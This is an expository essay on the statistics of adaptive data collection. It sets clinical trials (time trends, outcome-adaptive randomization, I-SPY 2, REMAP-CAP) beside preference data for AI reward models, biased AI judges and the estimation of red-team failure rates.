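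Both arguments require the developer to select comparisons before the verdict, using only recorded information. Discarding comparisons afterwards can break this condition. Suppose 60 of 100 judges prefer answer A and 40 prefer B, but 30 judges in each group have only a slight preference. If the developer drops every slight preference, as Anthropic's researchers dropped the weakest ones, A wins 30 to 10 and its apparent win rate rises from 60% to 75%. The reward model would learn a score difference of 1.1 instead of 0.4.

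### When the reward model is wrong

The likelihood argument also assumes that some setting of the reward model's weights gives the right probability for every verdict. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, fitting it recovers the true preferences for the pairs in the data, however often each appears. If the model is wrong, the fit is a compromise that weights each pair by how often people compared it.

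Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, but prefer C to A 60% of the time. A group can have circular preferences like these even if no member does. No set of scores can reproduce them, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The scores that fit best depend on how often each pair is compared.

| Pair | People's actual preference | Fit with equal numbers of comparisons | Fit with ten times as many A–C comparisons |
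|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 57% | 47% |
| B over C | 80% | 57% | 47% |
| A over C | 40% | 63% | 43% |

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, A gets the highest score and C the lowest. With ten times as many comparisons of A against C, the order reverses, although nobody's preferences have changed. A rule that favors close contests would push in that direction, because A against C is the closest. Collecting more data with the same rule would only make the developer more confident in the resulting order.

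Weighting is useful again here because dividing each comparison's contribution by its selection probability can restore whatever mix of comparisons the developer wants. The developer must specify that mix. The choice can affect the long-run answer only if the model is wrong, because it then helps define what is being estimated. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) handles this by defining the target in terms of a fixed rule for choosing options, separate from the changing rule that collected the data.

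A natural target for a reward model is the mix of answers the language model will write, but that mix shifts as the language model trains, towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. As one safeguard, Liu and colleagues describe subtracting a multiple of the reward model's uncertainty from each score. This penalises poorly tested answers more, but it depends on a trustworthy measure of uncertainty.

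A wrong model can also affect the selection rule itself. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, simulated a program that repeatedly faces one of two situations, coded as −4 and 1, and chooses between two options. In both situations, the first option earns 1/2 on average and the second earns 1/12. But the program uses a model in which an option's earnings are proportional to the code.

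If the program happens to use the first option mainly in situation 1, it fits a slope of about 0.4. This implies earnings of about −1.7 in situation −4, so the program avoids the option there. If it uses the option mainly in situation −4, it fits a slope of about −0.12, which implies a loss in situation 1. In both cases, the program's later choices produce data that fit the same slope again. Across 2,500 runs of 10,000 steps each, the slopes gathered around two values, and chance early in each run determined which one it ended up near.

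Weighted estimates were still right on average, but their distribution was not a bell curve, so the usual intervals failed. This happened even though the program always kept at least a 1% chance of choosing each option, so a small minimum probability is not enough by itself. Guo and Xu recommend a fixed minimum along with rules whose probabilities change smoothly with the estimates instead of jumping to whichever option is ahead. A modern reward model is far more flexible than a single slope, so a developer should expect milder versions of this problem, most likely for qualities that the reward model represents badly.

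### When an AI model is the judge

AI judges add another source of error, because their verdicts can differ systematically from those of the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn. Developers can check a judge against human verdicts on an ordinary sample of comparisons, but *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result may not hold for the comparisons that a selection rule picks.

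Suppose half of the ordinary sample is casual conversation and half is computer code. The judge picks the longer answer 10 percentage points more often than people do in conversation, and 10 points less often in code. These differences cancel out over the whole sample. If the selection rule then takes 80% of its comparisons from conversation, the judge picks the longer answer 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points more often than people do. A reward model trained on these verdicts as if they were human will learn to reward length.

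Du and colleagues fit the human preferences and the judge's deviations together. This works only if the comparisons can tell the two apart. With one feature for each, the information about the human preference that remains after allowing for the judge's deviation is

$$I_{\text{remaining}}=A-\frac{C^2}{D}$$

where $A$ is the information about the preference if the deviation were already known, $D$ is the information about the deviation, and $C$ measures how much they overlap. Suppose people value detail and the judge may also have a taste for length. A hundred verdicts on evenly matched answers give $A = D = 25$, if the answers in each pair differ by one unit on both features. If the more detailed answer is always the longer one, $C$ is also 25 and nothing remains. If it is longer in three-quarters of the pairs, $C$ is 12.5 and 18.75 units remain. If it is longer in exactly half, all 25 remain.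 A rule that looks only at $A$ would rate these three sets of comparisons equally.

Du and colleagues propose a selection method that uses the remaining information and prioritizes errors that would change what the language model does. They tested it with 17 AI judges and 15 budgets on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. It reduced the average loss from training on imperfect scores by 29.1% relative to a similar method that ignored the overlap, as measured by a stand-in for the trained language model. It also predicted human preferences better on comparisons outside the training data.

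Both methods accounted for the judge's bias when fitting the scores, so the gain came from choosing better comparisons. The better-performing method needs earlier human and AI verdicts to learn what kinds of bias to expect. Du and colleagues show that if it learns these badly, it can perform worse than the other method.

### Failure rates in actual use

The largest error in published failure rates often comes from the mix of prompts, as in the earlier example of medicine questions. Suppose a model fails on 20% of prompts in one weak area that makes up 5% of use, and on 2% of prompts everywhere else. Its failure rate in use is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. If testers send 90% of their prompts to the weak area, 18.2% of the tests fail. The measured rate for each area is still correct on average, but a larger sample with the same mix would only give a more precise estimate of the 18.2%.

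Weighting each area's rate by its share of use brings the estimate back to 2.9%, but makes it less precise than if the tests had followed actual use. Only 100 of the 1,000 tests cover the areas that make up 95% of use, so the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points instead of about 0.5. The best division for estimating the overall rate follows the logic of Neyman allocation and puts about 13% of the tests in the weak area, which is more than its 5% share of use but far less than the 90% it received.

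Reweighting by area works only if the tests within each area resemble real prompts from that area. Red-teamers look for the hardest prompts, so they might see failures in 60% of their attempts in an area where users see 20%. Multiplying 60% by the area's share of use gives a figure that looks precise but has no clear meaning. Weighting each prompt by its probability of selection isn't possible either, because we don't know how likely human testers were to choose it.

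Defining the weak area after seeing the results creates the same problem as reporting only the winner. Suppose a model fails on 5% of prompts in each of ten areas, and testers try 20 prompts in each. The area that looks worst will show a failure rate of about 13% on average, but fresh tests in that area would average about 5%.

The areas that looked safe are more worrying. Suppose testers run 180 more prompts in an area only if the first 20 turn up at least one failure. If the true failure rate is 5%, they will abandon the area 36% of the time and record a rate of zero. Including those cases, the recorded rate averages 3.4%. This is the same covariance bias, but here a "success" for the testers is a failure of the model. Returning to known weaknesses therefore makes the raw overall failure rate too high and the rates for individual areas too low. A developer who corrects only the mix of areas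 will underestimate the model's overall failure rate.

A simpler approach is to reserve some of the tests for prompts drawn at random from real use. With 200 such prompts out of 1,000, the developer could estimate the overall rate with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. That is slightly lower than the error from reweighting in the example with 90% of tests in the weak area, and the estimate does not depend on how anyone defines the areas. The testers could use the other 800 prompts to look for failures wherever they liked.

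## What happens when conditions change while data are collected

In the examples so far, a treatment worked equally well for the first patient and the last. This is rarely true in real trials. Surgeons improve with practice, standard care gets better, and a new vaccine can make a disease milder. The mix of patients changes too. BATTLE-1, a lung cancer trial, enrolled more smokers near the end of its three years than at the start, as Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017) note in *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses*.

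Equal randomization protects well against bias from such time trends because each arm gets a similar mix of early and late patients. If the odds of assignment also change during the trial, one arm can end up with most of the late patients, and the trend then looks like a treatment effect. Critics of adaptive randomization raise this objection more than any other.

### A difference that the treatment did not cause

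Suppose a new treatment is exactly as good as the control. Both succeed 40% of the time in the first half of a trial and 60% in the second, perhaps because nursing care has improved. The trial assigns 90 of the first 100 patients to the new treatment, and 10 of the second 100.

| | New treatment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 36 of 90 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Second half | 6 of 10 (60%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
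| Whole trial | 42 of 100 (42%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

The raw rates differ by 16 points. In about 63% of repeats of this trial, investigators using the usual test would conclude that the new treatment is worse.

Comparing the treatments within each half removes the false difference, but comparing 90 patients with 10 is imprecise. The variance is proportional to 1/90 + 1/10, or 0.111, compared with 1/50 + 1/50, or 0.04, for an even split. Proschan and Evans conclude that, with these randomization odds, the trial would need about 2.8 times as many patients to match the power of one with equal randomization. Here that means about 556 patients instead of 200.

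They chose those odds to make the problem obvious, but an adaptive trial would normally start with an even split. Suppose it assigns 50 patients to each arm in the first half, then gives 90 of the next 100 to whichever arm is slightly ahead. If the success rate in both arms again rises from 40% in the first half to 60% in the second, the leader's overall rate is about 53% and the other arm's is 43%, so the false difference shrinks to 10 points. Comparing the arms within each half, and giving more weight to the balanced half, would take about 1.5 times as many patients as equal randomization to reach the same precision.

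The direction of the trend also matters. When outcomes improve over time, the leading arm gets most of the later patients, who do better, and this widens its lead. The rule therefore reinforces a lucky start. When outcomes get worse, the leading arm's average falls faster than the other arm's, and the rule tends to send patients back to the other arm.

### Some rules are far more vulnerable than others

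Villar, Bowden and Wason simulated trials of equally good treatments whose success rate started at 30% and rose steadily by up to 24 percentage points, with 5,000 trials for each setting. Robertson and colleagues summarize the false positive rates for trials with two arms and 100 patients, randomized in groups of ten. The target rate was 5%.

| Rule | No trend | Success rate rises by 24 points |
|---|---|---|
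| Equal randomization | About 5% | About 5% |
| Square-root rule | Just over 5% | Just over 5% |
| Damped Thompson sampling | About 9% | Almost 15% |
| Forward-looking Gittins index | 5% | Almost 25% |

A trend barely affects the square-root rule because the rule assigns treatments at nearly equal odds when they perform about equally well. The Gittins rule can stop using a treatment after a few poor results. Damped Thompson sampling produces too many false positives even without a trend, so changing conditions account for only part of its 15% false-positive rate.

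How much this matters depends on how large real trends are. Villar and colleagues found substantial inflation for the vulnerable rules when the success rate rose by 8 percentage points or more. They conclude that a trend is a concern only if it changes the success rate by more than a quarter, and a rise from 30% to 38% is just over that. Robertson and colleagues treat this as a reason not to exaggerate the problem, though they acknowledge that few researchers have tried to measure trends in actual trials. A change of that size seems quite possible in a trial that lasts for years.

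### Remedies and their costs

A randomization test protects against any trend, even one that nobody has noticed. Each rerun of the assignment rule keeps the outcomes in their original order, so it contains the same trend. With this test, the Gittins rule's false positive rate stayed below 5% even when the success rate rose by 24 points.

This protection greatly reduces power. In simulated trials of 150 patients, with success rates of 30% and 70% and no trend, trials with equal randomization detected the difference 99% of the time. Trials using the Gittins rule detected it 81% of the time with an adjusted version of Fisher's exact test and 61% with the randomization test. The Gittins rule also gave about 87% of patients the better treatment and produced 22 more successes on average than equal randomization. The randomization test loses power because the Gittins rule often gives most patients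 to one arm even when the treatments are equal, so a lopsided result is less surprising. The test also requires a random assignment rule, since a deterministic one would make the same assignments in every rerun.

A stratified analysis compares the arms within periods and then combines the results. Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2026), in *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends*, define a period as a stretch of the trial with the same treatments available and the same odds of being assigned to each. Within a period, a trend affects the arms equally on average. The analysis works best if the odds change only a few times. A trial of 200 patients that changes its odds once, halfway through, has two periods of 100. If it changes them after every ten patients, and the odds reach nine to one, about 35% of the periods at those odds will have all ten patients on one arm and contribute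 nothing to the comparison. But changing the odds less often means moving patients to the better treatment more slowly.

Investigators can instead include the trend in a statistical model. When Villar and colleagues gave the model the correct shape of the trend, the false positive rate returned to about 5%, although the Gittins rule needed a further correction for trials in which one arm had only failures. In real trials, investigators don't know the shape. If the trend comes from a change in the kind of patient enrolled, and investigators have recorded the relevant trait, they can adjust for the trait directly. In one simulation, where the share of patients with a favourable trait rose from 50% to 95%, this adjustment reduced the Gittins rule's false positive rate from about 17% to 6%.

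Protecting the control group, so that it always gets at least an equal share of patients, works well in trials with several new treatments. Villar and colleagues compared this design with two others in trials of 200 patients, where one of two new treatments was better and the distribution of one patient trait changed over time. All the analyses adjusted for that trait.

| Rule | Share of patients on the best treatment | Average successes | Power |
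|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 33% | 117 | 70% |
| Forward-looking Gittins index | 78% | 135 | 37% |
| The same, with a protected control group | 56% | 126 | 77% |

Protecting the control group's share works because control patients then enter at a steady rate throughout the trial. Suppose the control group in the earlier example gets 50 patients in each half, while the leading new treatment gets 50 in the first half and 90 in the second. The control averages 50% and the leader 53%, so the false difference shrinks from 10 points to 3. The method doesn't help a trial with only two arms, because fixing the control's share at half also fixes the treatment's share.

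### Control patients from earlier years

A related dispute concerns platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group and can add treatments after the trial starts. If a treatment joins in the third year, the control patients who enrol from then on are its concurrent controls, and those from the first two years are non-concurrent controls. Including the non-concurrent controls would make the comparison more precise without enrolling anyone else, but none of them could have received the new treatment. The comparison would therefore be only partly randomized, even if the odds of assignment never changed. The Harvard ECMO doctors ran a similar risk when they relied on old hospital records.

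In *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials*, Lee and Wason (2020) simulated how large the error could be. If outcomes improve by 8% of a standard deviation when the new treatment joins, and three-quarters of the controls enrolled earlier, the improvement benefits every patient on the new treatment but only a quarter of the controls. Pooling all the controls therefore exaggerates the treatment's effect by 6% of a standard deviation, which is a serious error in a trial designed to detect an effect of 15%.

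Adjusting for a straight-line trend still left an error of about 3%, because the actual change was sudden. Adjusting for a jump at the right moment removed the error, but the earlier controls then added almost no information. Lee and Wason advise leaving out the earlier controls if the trial must strictly control false positives. Including them can help if the trend is small and the aim is the most accurate estimate, because the gain in precision can outweigh a small bias.

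*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* describes a compromise called the Bayesian Time Machine, which the breast cancer trial I-SPY 2 used. It assumes that outcomes in the control group change smoothly over time, so it gives recent controls more weight than old ones. In simulations, its estimates had a smaller mean squared error than those from concurrent controls alone or from all controls pooled. The assumption is less reasonable if a new drug suddenly becomes standard care.

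Bofill Roig and colleagues raise the more basic question of whose benefit the trial should estimate. Most adjustments assume that the treatment helps by the same amount in every period. Suppose instead that it raises the success rate by 10 points in one period and 20 in the next. Each period has 300 patients, but 200 of those in the second receive a different new drug. The average benefit is 15 points across everyone who could have received the treatment, but 12.5 across only those assigned to the treatment or the control. Both averages are correct, but unless investigators choose between them in advance, the assignment odds may determine which one the trial estimates.

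### What changes in AI data

Developers themselves cause many of the changes in AI data. Each new version of a model writes different answers, which is one reason Meta has to retrain its reward model so often. A developer may also tell raters to penalise padding, so that a preference for long answers suddenly disappears. The dates of these changes are known, so an analyst can divide the data into periods, but gradual changes in raters, users and attackers are harder to date.

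*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best measurement of changing judges. It analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of models that did not change. Voters did not know which models they were judging, and could choose an answer, call a tie or say both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in each of 14 pairs with plenty of votes both early and late, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

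Most of the rise probably came from the judges, who either raised their standards or noticed more flaws, rather than from harder prompts. Accounting for the prompts' language, topic, difficulty and length lowered the estimate only to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 for easy, single-question English prompts. The share also rose by 1.90 points a month when Chen and colleagues followed the same voters over time. They identified voters by network address and did not have the text of the prompts, so they could not rule out every other explanation.

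The choice between two answers was much steadier. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about 66.5% of the time, with no trend over the year. This share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, but that figure is based on far fewer votes and a small set of early models. The share also combines many pairs of models, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out.

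There is less evidence on fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses a dataset in which people labelled 200 images one after another. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people became more than 10 points less accurate in the second half of their session. Some of them seem to have stopped trying. The decline was easy to measure because the images have correct labels, but it may not be detectable when tired people compare two essays.

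Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress can also change which answers people prefer. If many raters have spent the day reading disturbing material, their judgements may all shift in the same direction, and adding more raters from the same group would not average the shift away. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but does not measure the effect. Public datasets usually lack the information needed for such a test, such as each rater's workload, breaks and what else they read that day.

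An AI judge's scores can change when its provider updates it. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items every day for a month. For most of them, waiting a month changed the scores less than switching to another chatbot did. Mistral was an exception. The typical change in its scores grew by about half, mostly because of one mid-month update to its system. Developers can avoid this problem by using a model with fixed weights. Otherwise, they can have the new version judge the old answers again, whereas a trial cannot treat last year's patients again under this year's conditions.

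### Which trends cancel when answers are side by side

When one person compares two answers to the same prompt, both answers face the same judge on the same day. An addition to the Bradley-Terry model shows which changes this removes. Let $m$ be the rater's leniency that day, $\beta$ their reliability, $x$ the length of an answer and $w$ the value they place on length. The scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ cover everything else about the answers. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, then

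$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(r_A+m)-(r_B+m)+w(x_A-x_B)\big]\Big)$$

The leniency $m$ cancels because a harsh rater lowers both answers' scores by the same amount. Carelessness does not cancel, but if the answers are equally long, it only makes them look closer in quality.

A change in what raters value can reverse the result, even when they compare the answers side by side. Suppose answer A scores one point higher than answer B but is also one unit longer, and raters with a reliability of 1 initially don't care about length, so $w$ is 0. If they later come to dislike long answers and $w$ falls to −2, A's chance of winning drops from 73% to 27%.

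It also doesn't protect rankings that link models through shared opponents. Suppose models B and C are equally good, and both write longer answers than model A. Each beats A 60% of the time in the first half of a project. Then the developer tells raters to penalise padding, and each beats A only 40% of the time. A selection rule matches B against A 90 times in the first half and 10 times in the second, and matches C against A 10 times in the first half and 90 times in the second. B wins 58% of its contests and C wins 42%, the same false difference of 16 points as in the medical example. If raters had compared B and C directly, each would have won about half the time in both periods.

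Public rankings have this weakness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the types of prompt on Chatbot Arena change over time, while older models leave the site and their scores stop updating. A retired model's record is therefore much like data from non-concurrent controls. In the paper's simulation with changing prompts, retiring some models produced a completely different ranking from keeping them all.

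When raters judge answers one at a time, two models' answers may be rated by different people or on different dates, so changing conditions can bias the comparison. Suppose model A's acceptance rate is always 5 percentage points higher than model B's. In the first half of a project, raters accept 85% of A's answers and 80% of B's. In the second half, their standards rise and the rates fall to 70% and 65%. An adaptive program collects 50 ratings of each model in the first half, then 90 of A and 10 of B in the second. Overall, A's acceptance rate is 75.4% and B's is 77.5%. A looks worse because a larger share of its ratings came from the second half, when raters were stricter.

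Changing conditions affect failure rates in the same way, and failure rates also depend on who is trying to make the model fail. Suppose attackers succeed in 5% of attempts against an old model in January, and in 8% against its replacement in June. The rise could come from a weaker model or from better attackers, and finding out which requires having June's attackers try the old model again. If they succeed 20% of the time, the attackers have improved and the new model resists them better. This comparison may understate the new model's improvement, since attackers who had practised on the old model would probably break it more often.

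### Anchor items and a steady random sample

An anchor item is a saved prompt with fixed answers that the developer gives to judges repeatedly. Because the answers stay the same, a change in the verdicts must come from the judges or their instructions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends periodic audits for drifting annotators, along with calibration tasks, which serve the same purpose as anchor items.

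A developer needs many anchors because individual verdicts vary a lot. In two public preference datasets, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the same people often gave clearly different scores to similar prompts, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence of drift. Suppose judges prefer the better answer in a set of anchors 75% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%, a developer would need about 1,250 independent judgements before the change and as many after. Detecting a fall to 65% would take about 330 in each period. A large company could manage these numbers, but they would be expensive for a small project.

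Chen and colleagues tested a looser kind of anchor, in which the models stay fixed but users keep writing new prompts. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in harshness from the other models' contests and subtracted it from that model's results. This correction reduced the average upward trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, which is good evidence that most of the drift affected all the models alike and that a reference group can correct for it.

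Anchors can still give misleading results. Judges may recognise them, especially if there are few. A set of anchors about tact would not reveal a change in how people judge computer code. And if the old answers become so poor by current standards that judges reject all of them, the anchors can no longer show further change. Replacing a few anchors at a time helps, provided the old and new ones are used together for a while.

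Anchors also don't capture changes in what users ask. To measure those changes, the developer needs to keep randomly sampling current use throughout the project. This sample works like a protected control group, because the selection rule cannot shift it towards one period.

| What the developer repeats | What stays the same | What could explain a change |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of saved answers | Prompts and answers | Judges or instructions |
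| Tests of an old model on new prompts | The model | Judges, users or attackers |
| A random sample of current use | The way of choosing prompts | Any of these, or the new model |

A burn-in cannot replace the steady sample. If a developer has 200 random tests to spend over ten months and uses them all in the first, they measure only that month. Running 20 a month gives a representative sample of the whole period, but an imprecise estimate for any single month. At a failure rate of 3%, the standard error of one month's estimate would be about 3.8 percentage points, larger than the rate itself. With 1,000 random tests a month it would be about 0.5 points, which is enough to notice a rise from 3% to 6%.

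Whether a developer should correct for drift depends on how they will use the data. If users now expect more, a reward model should learn their current standards, and correcting recent judgements to match those of 2023 would teach it outdated ones. But a developer who says that this year's model fails less often than last year's needs to judge both by the same standard. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting one measure that uses a fixed standard and another that uses the current standard.

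## Whether adapting gives better answers for the same amount of data

Correcting for bias and time trends usually makes estimates less precise, so adaptive data collection has to make up for that loss. A trial can do this by reaching an answer with fewer patients, and it may also treat more of them successfully. Adaptive collection of preference data can do it if fewer judgements are enough to train an equally good model. In both fields, the gain depends mainly on how many options there are and how much they differ.

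### Power with two treatments

In 2011 the statisticians Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin simulated two-arm trials using one adaptive rule, the damped form of Thompson sampling, and found that it had no advantage over fixed odds of 1:1 or 2:1. Yuan and Yin replied that year in a letter, *On the Usefulness of Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*, calling the finding important because fixed odds are much simpler to run, but questioning its basis. In 2015 Peter Thall and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion to Korn and Freidlin's.

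With only two treatments, each patient who moves to the better one leaves less data on the other. Suppose outcomes vary equally on both treatments, and a share $\rho$ of patients receives A. Compared with an even split, the number of patients needed for the same precision is

$$\frac{n_\rho}{n_{\text{equal}}}=\frac{1}{4\rho(1-\rho)}$$

For the same precision, a 60:40 split needs only 4% more patients than an equal split and a 75:25 split needs 33% more, but the 90:10 split from the earlier time-trend example needs 2.8 times as many. Mild adaptation therefore requires few extra patients. A rule whose split varies widely from trial to trial needs more patients than its average split suggests, because the most lopsided trials lose so much precision.

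In *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, Smith and Villar simulated this trade-off for trials of 116 patients with continuous outcomes. Equal randomization had a power of 90%. Thompson sampling gave the better treatment to 73% of patients and still had a power of 87%. Two more aggressive rules gave it to 88% and 89% of patients, but their power fell to 55% and 35%. The split between treatments varied much more under the rule with 35% power, which helps explain why its power was so much lower despite the similar average.

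Zhu, Rosenberger and Hu also wrote a reply to Korn and Freidlin in 2011, but missed the journal's four-week deadline. It appeared in Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), *A historical note*. They compared the rules at equal power, by enlarging or shrinking each simulated trial until it had an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the treatments. These are the results for success rates of 20% on the control and 35% on the new treatment.

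| Assignment | Patients needed | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1:1 | 219 | 159 | 73% |
| Fixed 2:1 in favour of the new treatment | 240 | 168 | 70% |
| Damped Thompson sampling | 218 | 152 | 70% |
| Square-root rule | 210 | 150 | 71% |

Better assignment under the square-root rule prevents only about two failures compared with equal randomization. The trial has nine fewer failures in total, but the rest of that difference comes from enrolling nine fewer patients, most of whom would have failed treatment anyway. Damped Thompson sampling does more for the patients who enter the trial.

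Even the saving of nine patients looks too large. The best possible split, according to the formula for Neyman allocation, would save only about 1% of patients here, or two out of 219. It would save almost none in the letter's other two examples, yet Zhu and colleagues report savings of two and four patients. Simulation error or a slightly higher false positive rate could explain the extra savings, but the letter doesn't give the false positive rates. The results are good evidence that a well-chosen rule can preserve power, but weak evidence that it increases power with two arms.

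In a commentary published with the letter, Sofía Villar lists other assumptions behind Korn and Freidlin's conclusion. Korn and Freidlin did not allow trials to stop early, although adaptive randomization probably works best with early stopping. They also assumed that the control was never the better treatment. This favours a fixed 2:1 split, which would give two-thirds of the patients the worse treatment until the trial ended if the control were better.

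*Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* tested adaptive rules in simulations of a large British trial of Covid-19 treatments. With two arms, equal randomization had the highest power, and the adaptive rules did about as well as a fixed unequal split. The choice of rule also made little difference to power within subgroups. Power reached 90% in the subgroup where the treatment worked best, but never reached 80% in another.

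### When the worse treatment gets more patients

Average results can hide how often adaptive randomization assigns more patients to the worse treatment. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014), in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, therefore looked at how many patients end up in each arm. In later simulations of trials with up to 200 patients, they found that Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of assigning at least 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one.

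Robertson and colleagues tested more rules in a similar way, without early stopping. The table gives their results for 200 patients when the two treatments have success rates of 25% and 35%. If every patient received the better treatment, the trial would have 70 successes on average.

| Rule | Average successes | Chance that the worse treatment gets over 20 more patients | Patients on the better treatment, in the middle 95% of trials |
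|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization, by coin toss | 60 | 7% | 86 to 114 |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 14% | 9 to 195 |
| Damped Thompson, exponent 1/2 | 64 | 9% | 55 to 187 |
| Damped Thompson, exponent rising to 1/2 | 63 | 4% | 86 to 161 |
| Forward-looking Gittins index | 66 | 11% | 12 to 195 |
| Urn | 61 | 1% | 92 to 122 |
| Square-root rule | 61 | 0.3% | 95 to 123 |

The critics are right about Thompson sampling in this case, and the 14% understates the problem. When Thompson sampling favors the worse treatment, it can assign 191 patients to it and produce nine fewer successes than an even split, compared with an average of 1.4 fewer when unlucky coin tosses assign 114 patients to that treatment.

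The urn and the square-root rule almost never produce a large imbalance toward the worse treatment, but they gain only one success. Damping with a rising exponent is a better compromise because it gains three successes and has a lower risk of such an imbalance than tossing a coin. Randomizing in balanced blocks removes that risk entirely and is simpler, so it suits investigators who care most about equal groups.

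This trial is too small to detect a ten-point difference reliably. Even with equal randomization, its power is only about 34%. Robertson and colleagues also simulated trials of 654 patients, enough for 80% power. With Thompson sampling in these larger trials, the chance that the worse treatment would get at least 10% more of the patients fell to 4%. Successes averaged 220, compared with 196 under equal randomization and 229 if every patient had received the better treatment. But in the worst 2.5% of trials, at least 505 of the 654 patients still received the worse treatment.

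A larger difference between treatments also helps. With 200 patients and success rates of 25% and 45%, Thompson sampling had a 3% chance of a large imbalance toward the worse treatment and produced 85 successes, against 70 for equal randomization. The risk of such an imbalance is highest when the treatments are nearly equal, but the imbalance also does the least harm then. If the success rates differ by one percentage point, putting 191 of the 200 patients on the worse treatment loses less than one success on average compared with equal randomization.

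### Why more arms help

In a trial with several new treatments, investigators can assign fewer patients to the worst ones without weakening the most important comparison, between the best treatment and the control. Suppose a trial compares four new drugs with a control in 250 patients, and only one of the drugs works. Equal randomization puts 50 patients in each arm, so 150 of them receive drugs that don't work. If the investigators instead start with 20 patients in each arm and split the other 150 evenly between the control and the good drug, both groups end up with 95. An equally randomized trial would need 475 patients to compare them as precisely.

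This calculation assumes that the investigators pick the right drug after the first stage. If the good drug works in 50% of patients and each of the others in 30%, at least one of the poor drugs will be ahead after that stage about 16% of the time. Investigators who keep only the leader would then lose the good drug. Adaptive randomization instead assigns fewer patients to the drugs that are behind, so they can still recover from an unlucky start.

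Simulations of multi-arm trials disagree about whether adapting helps. Korn and Freidlin found that damped Thompson sampling needed more patients than equal randomization with four arms. *Worth Adapting?* (Lee, Chen and Yin, 2012) reached a similar conclusion about power with three arms. But both studies tested only versions of Thompson sampling. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of three-arm trials in which a multi-arm extension of the square-root rule raised power by two to four percentage points. In other simulations, Thompson-style rules had more power than designs that drop arms at fixed stages, provided that only one treatment worked.

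These studies also define power differently. It can mean the chance of detecting any difference among the arms, of showing that the best drug beats the control, or of detecting every drug that works. A rule that concentrates patients on one promising drug may be good at showing that the best drug beats the control but bad at detecting every drug that works. Power also depends on the size of the control group. In the earlier simulation with two new treatments, the Gittins rule had more power than equal randomization only when it protected the size of that group.

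A developer who has trained 20 versions of a model and wants to release the best one can benefit in the same way. The developer has little reason to keep testing the worst versions to find out exactly how bad they are.

### I-SPY 2, BATTLE and REMAP-CAP

I-SPY 2 tests drugs that patients with early breast cancer take before surgery. The investigators sort tumours into types using markers such as hormone receptors and the protein HER2. They then give patients with each type a higher chance of getting the drugs that have done well against it. A drug "graduates" when the investigators predict from the results that it would probably succeed in a larger trial.

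In 2016 the investigators reported that neratinib had graduated for patients whose tumours were HER2-positive but lacked hormone receptors. They estimated that it eliminated the cancer by the time of surgery in 56% of these patients, compared with 33% on standard treatment. The 95% intervals were wide (37–73% and 11–54%).

Critics have pointed out that 57% of the patients on neratinib had HER2-positive tumours, compared with 28% of the control group. This imbalance is an expected result of I-SPY 2's design, because the odds of receiving neratinib depended on tumour type and rose for the types where the drug was doing well. In an ordinary trial, the same imbalance would suggest a problem with the randomization.

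The imbalance would still distort a comparison of all neratinib patients with all control patients. If 40% of HER2-positive patients and 20% of the others responded to either treatment, the overall response rates would be about 31% on neratinib and 26% in the control group, even though neratinib was no better than standard treatment. The published result was for a single type of tumour. Comparing patients with the same type removes this false difference, but it doesn't remove differences between patients who enrolled early and those who enrolled late.

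The comparison within types also loses some precision. The neratinib group had 115 patients and the control group had 78, so based on the percentages, about 65 and 22 of them were HER2-positive. Those 87 patients give about as much precision as 66 split evenly between the two groups. In return, the trial collected more data on neratinib where it seemed to work.

We can't tell from I-SPY 2's results how much adaptive assignment contributed, because nobody ran the same trial with equal odds. The investigators could have used the graduation rule, the shared control group and the sorting by tumour type without adaptive assignment. Robertson and colleagues say the trial's main feature is arguably its ability to graduate, drop and add treatments. They also say the lung cancer trial BATTLE was mainly trying to match treatments to tumour markers. BATTLE set each patient's odds according to how well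 the treatments had worked in patients with similar markers. Its success at finding such matches would therefore be evidence for the whole design rather than for the changing odds alone.

REMAP-CAP tests several kinds of treatment at once in patients with severe pneumonia, and its investigators adapted it for Covid-19. They planned to use Bayesian probabilities to adjust each patient's odds of being assigned to a treatment. In 2021 they reported that 36% of patients in the control group died in hospital, compared with 28% on tocilizumab and 22% on sarilumab, two drugs that block an inflammatory signal. They calculated a probability of over 99.9% that tocilizumab was better than no drug of this kind.

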